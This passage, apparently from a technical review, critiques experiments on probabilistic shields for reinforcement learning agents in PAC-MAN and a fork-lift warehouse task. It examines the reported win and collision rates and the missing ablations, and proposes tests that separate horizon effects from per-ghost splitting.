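| 4 | 303 | 0.59 | 41% |
| 8 | 420 | 0.71 | 29% |

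The last column follows from the win rate, because every run ends in either a full delivery or a collision. Unlike in the largest maze, most of the gain comes from fewer collisions, which account for about 550 points of the 606-point difference between no shield and eight crossings.

Even with eight shielded crossings, almost three runs in ten ended in a collision. Jansen and colleagues report that shielding more crossings had very little effect, so unshielded crossings probably do not explain most of the remaining collisions. More likely, the shield allowed actions that turned out to be dangerous, or the avatar reached places where every action was dangerous.

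The critical places must be chosen with care, because the crossing where a collision happens may not be the one where the avatar could have avoided it. For example, if the avatar turns into a narrow aisle leading to the exit while another fork-lift is coming out, a shield that covers only the crossing at the far end acts too late. The computed risks also assume that the avatar makes the safest choice at every later crossing, even where nothing prevents a worse one.

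### What the scores leave open

Jansen and colleagues claim in their abstract that learning with a shield needs "orders of magnitude fewer episodes". The published results don't establish this. The learning curves average every ten episodes and stop at 300, so they can directly show a speed-up of at most a factor of 30. To measure a larger one, the researchers would have to train the unshielded agent until it reached the shielded agent's score, if it ever did. The episode count also leaves out the games they watched beforehand to learn how the ghosts move.

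The shielded agent also has more information than the unshielded one. The learner's inputs show whether a ghost is one step away, but not where the ghosts are beyond that. The shield uses every ghost's position and a model of its behaviour. Part of the benefit may therefore come from this information and not from blocking actions. The experimenters could test this by giving an unshielded learner the computed risks as extra features. They could also run an agent that picks at random among the allowed actions, to measure how much of the score is due to the shield alone.

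Jansen and colleagues also do not report how many times they repeated each experiment or how much the results varied. The 2018 version lists the same number of model-checking calls for the 9×7 maze, but it lists the shielded agent's win rate as 0.52 instead of 0.84. The difference of about 96 wins in 300 games is too large to be chance if the games were independent. Either some setting changed or the results vary a lot between training runs. The shield helped a great deal in both versions, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

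More important for the safety model, the paper does not compare predicted risks with observed accidents. To match the definition of action risk, the agent in such a test would have to make the safest choices for the rest of the horizon after each tested action, while the experimenter counted the captures. Of 1,000 actions with a predicted risk of 0.05, about 50 should end in a capture. If 150 did, the model would be understating the risk. Counting captures in ordinary training games would not be a fair test, because the learner often takes further risks after the action being tested.

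The experiments also include no comparison with an exact joint model, although one of the mazes looks small enough for one. The 17×6 maze has at most 102 places, so PAC-MAN and two ghosts have at most 102³ ≈ 1.06 million joint positions, or 3.2 million states when we include whose turn it is. If a state needs no other information, a desktop computer could calculate the exact ten-step risk for every state. Comparing these risks with the combined separate risks would show how often calculating the risks separately changes the shield's decision, and in which direction.

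Jansen and colleagues always used the reductions together and did not report an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. The method struggled with three ghosts, where its win rate was 0.07, but the experiments don't show which part of the method was responsible.

### Why the ghosts encircled PAC-MAN

Jansen and colleagues report that three or four ghosts encircled PAC-MAN. They mention the ten-step horizon as a possible cause, but not the separate calculation for each ghost, which could also be a cause.

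A ten-step horizon is too short when a trap takes more than ten steps to close, as in the dead-end aisle. An exact joint model with the same horizon would also fail there.

Splitting by ghost can fail even when the trap closes within ten steps, as in the pincer example. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because each calculation still contains only one ghost.

From the outside, the two failures look the same. To tell them apart, an experimenter could vary the horizon and the split independently in a maze with two ghosts, with a fixed δ and no weakening. If only one of the two is at fault, PAC-MAN should fare as follows:

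| Ghosts analysed | horizon | if the horizon is at fault | if the split is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| separately | 10 | encircled | encircled |
| separately | 20 | escapes | encircled |
| together | 10 | encircled | escapes |
| together | 20 | escapes | escapes |

If both are at fault, PAC-MAN escapes reliably only in the last case. In practice, the cases would differ only in how often PAC-MAN is caught, so the test would need many games from the same starting positions.

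For three ghosts, the experimenter could instead replay recorded games and recompute the risks of the moves PAC-MAN made shortly before each capture. If each agent can reach 40 places within the horizon, a joint model starting from one recorded position has at most 40⁴ ≈ 2.6 million joint positions. A move with a high joint risk but a low combined risk suggests that the split is the problem. If both risks are low at ten steps but the joint risk is high at twenty, the horizon was too short. If the shield computed a high risk but allowed the move anyway, the problem is δ or the weakening.

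The 9×7 maze has only one ghost, so there was nothing to split, yet the ghost still caught the shielded agent in 16% of games. Those captures must be due to the horizon, the behaviour model or the permissiveness of the shield. These factors plausibly contributed to captures in the larger mazes too, but the split may also have contributed there.

### Evidence from later experiments

Later experiments fill some of these gaps, but with other methods. For their 2025 overview article, Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone to deliver packages while a second drone might try to hit it. They counted safety violations throughout training and averaged the counts over five runs. The shield was deterministic and covered every possible move of the second drone, so the shielded agent never had an accident. It also learned much faster than the unshielded agent.

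However, the unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward. A large difference in training scores can therefore disappear with more training. The other experiment stopped after 300 episodes, so it doesn't show whether the same would have happened in PAC-MAN.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also left the coins out of the safety model when they tested their risk-budget shield on PAC-MAN, but they did not shorten the horizon or have several ghosts to split into separate models. Over 500,000 training steps, in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the agent kept the probability of capture within the limit of 0.01 per episode. This result supports the first reduction, which drops whatever affects only reward. The experiment doesn't test the split, and the win rates can't be compared directly because the shields differ.

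They also write that the method of Jansen and colleagues "may indeed violate safety in practice". Their experiments do not include that method, but the capture and collision rates above show that it may be unsafe.

A researcher who wanted to run the missing tests could start from existing code. Jansen and colleagues released their source code and videos on a project website. *Probabilistic Shielding* documents a public implementation of the risk-budget method, which includes a PAC-MAN example and lets the user supply the mapping from full states to the smaller safety model. With one ghost, that example has about 100,000 states, because each agent has roughly 300 combinations of position and direction. A second ghost would raise the total to about 30 million, so a smaller maze would be better for comparing separate risks with exact ones.
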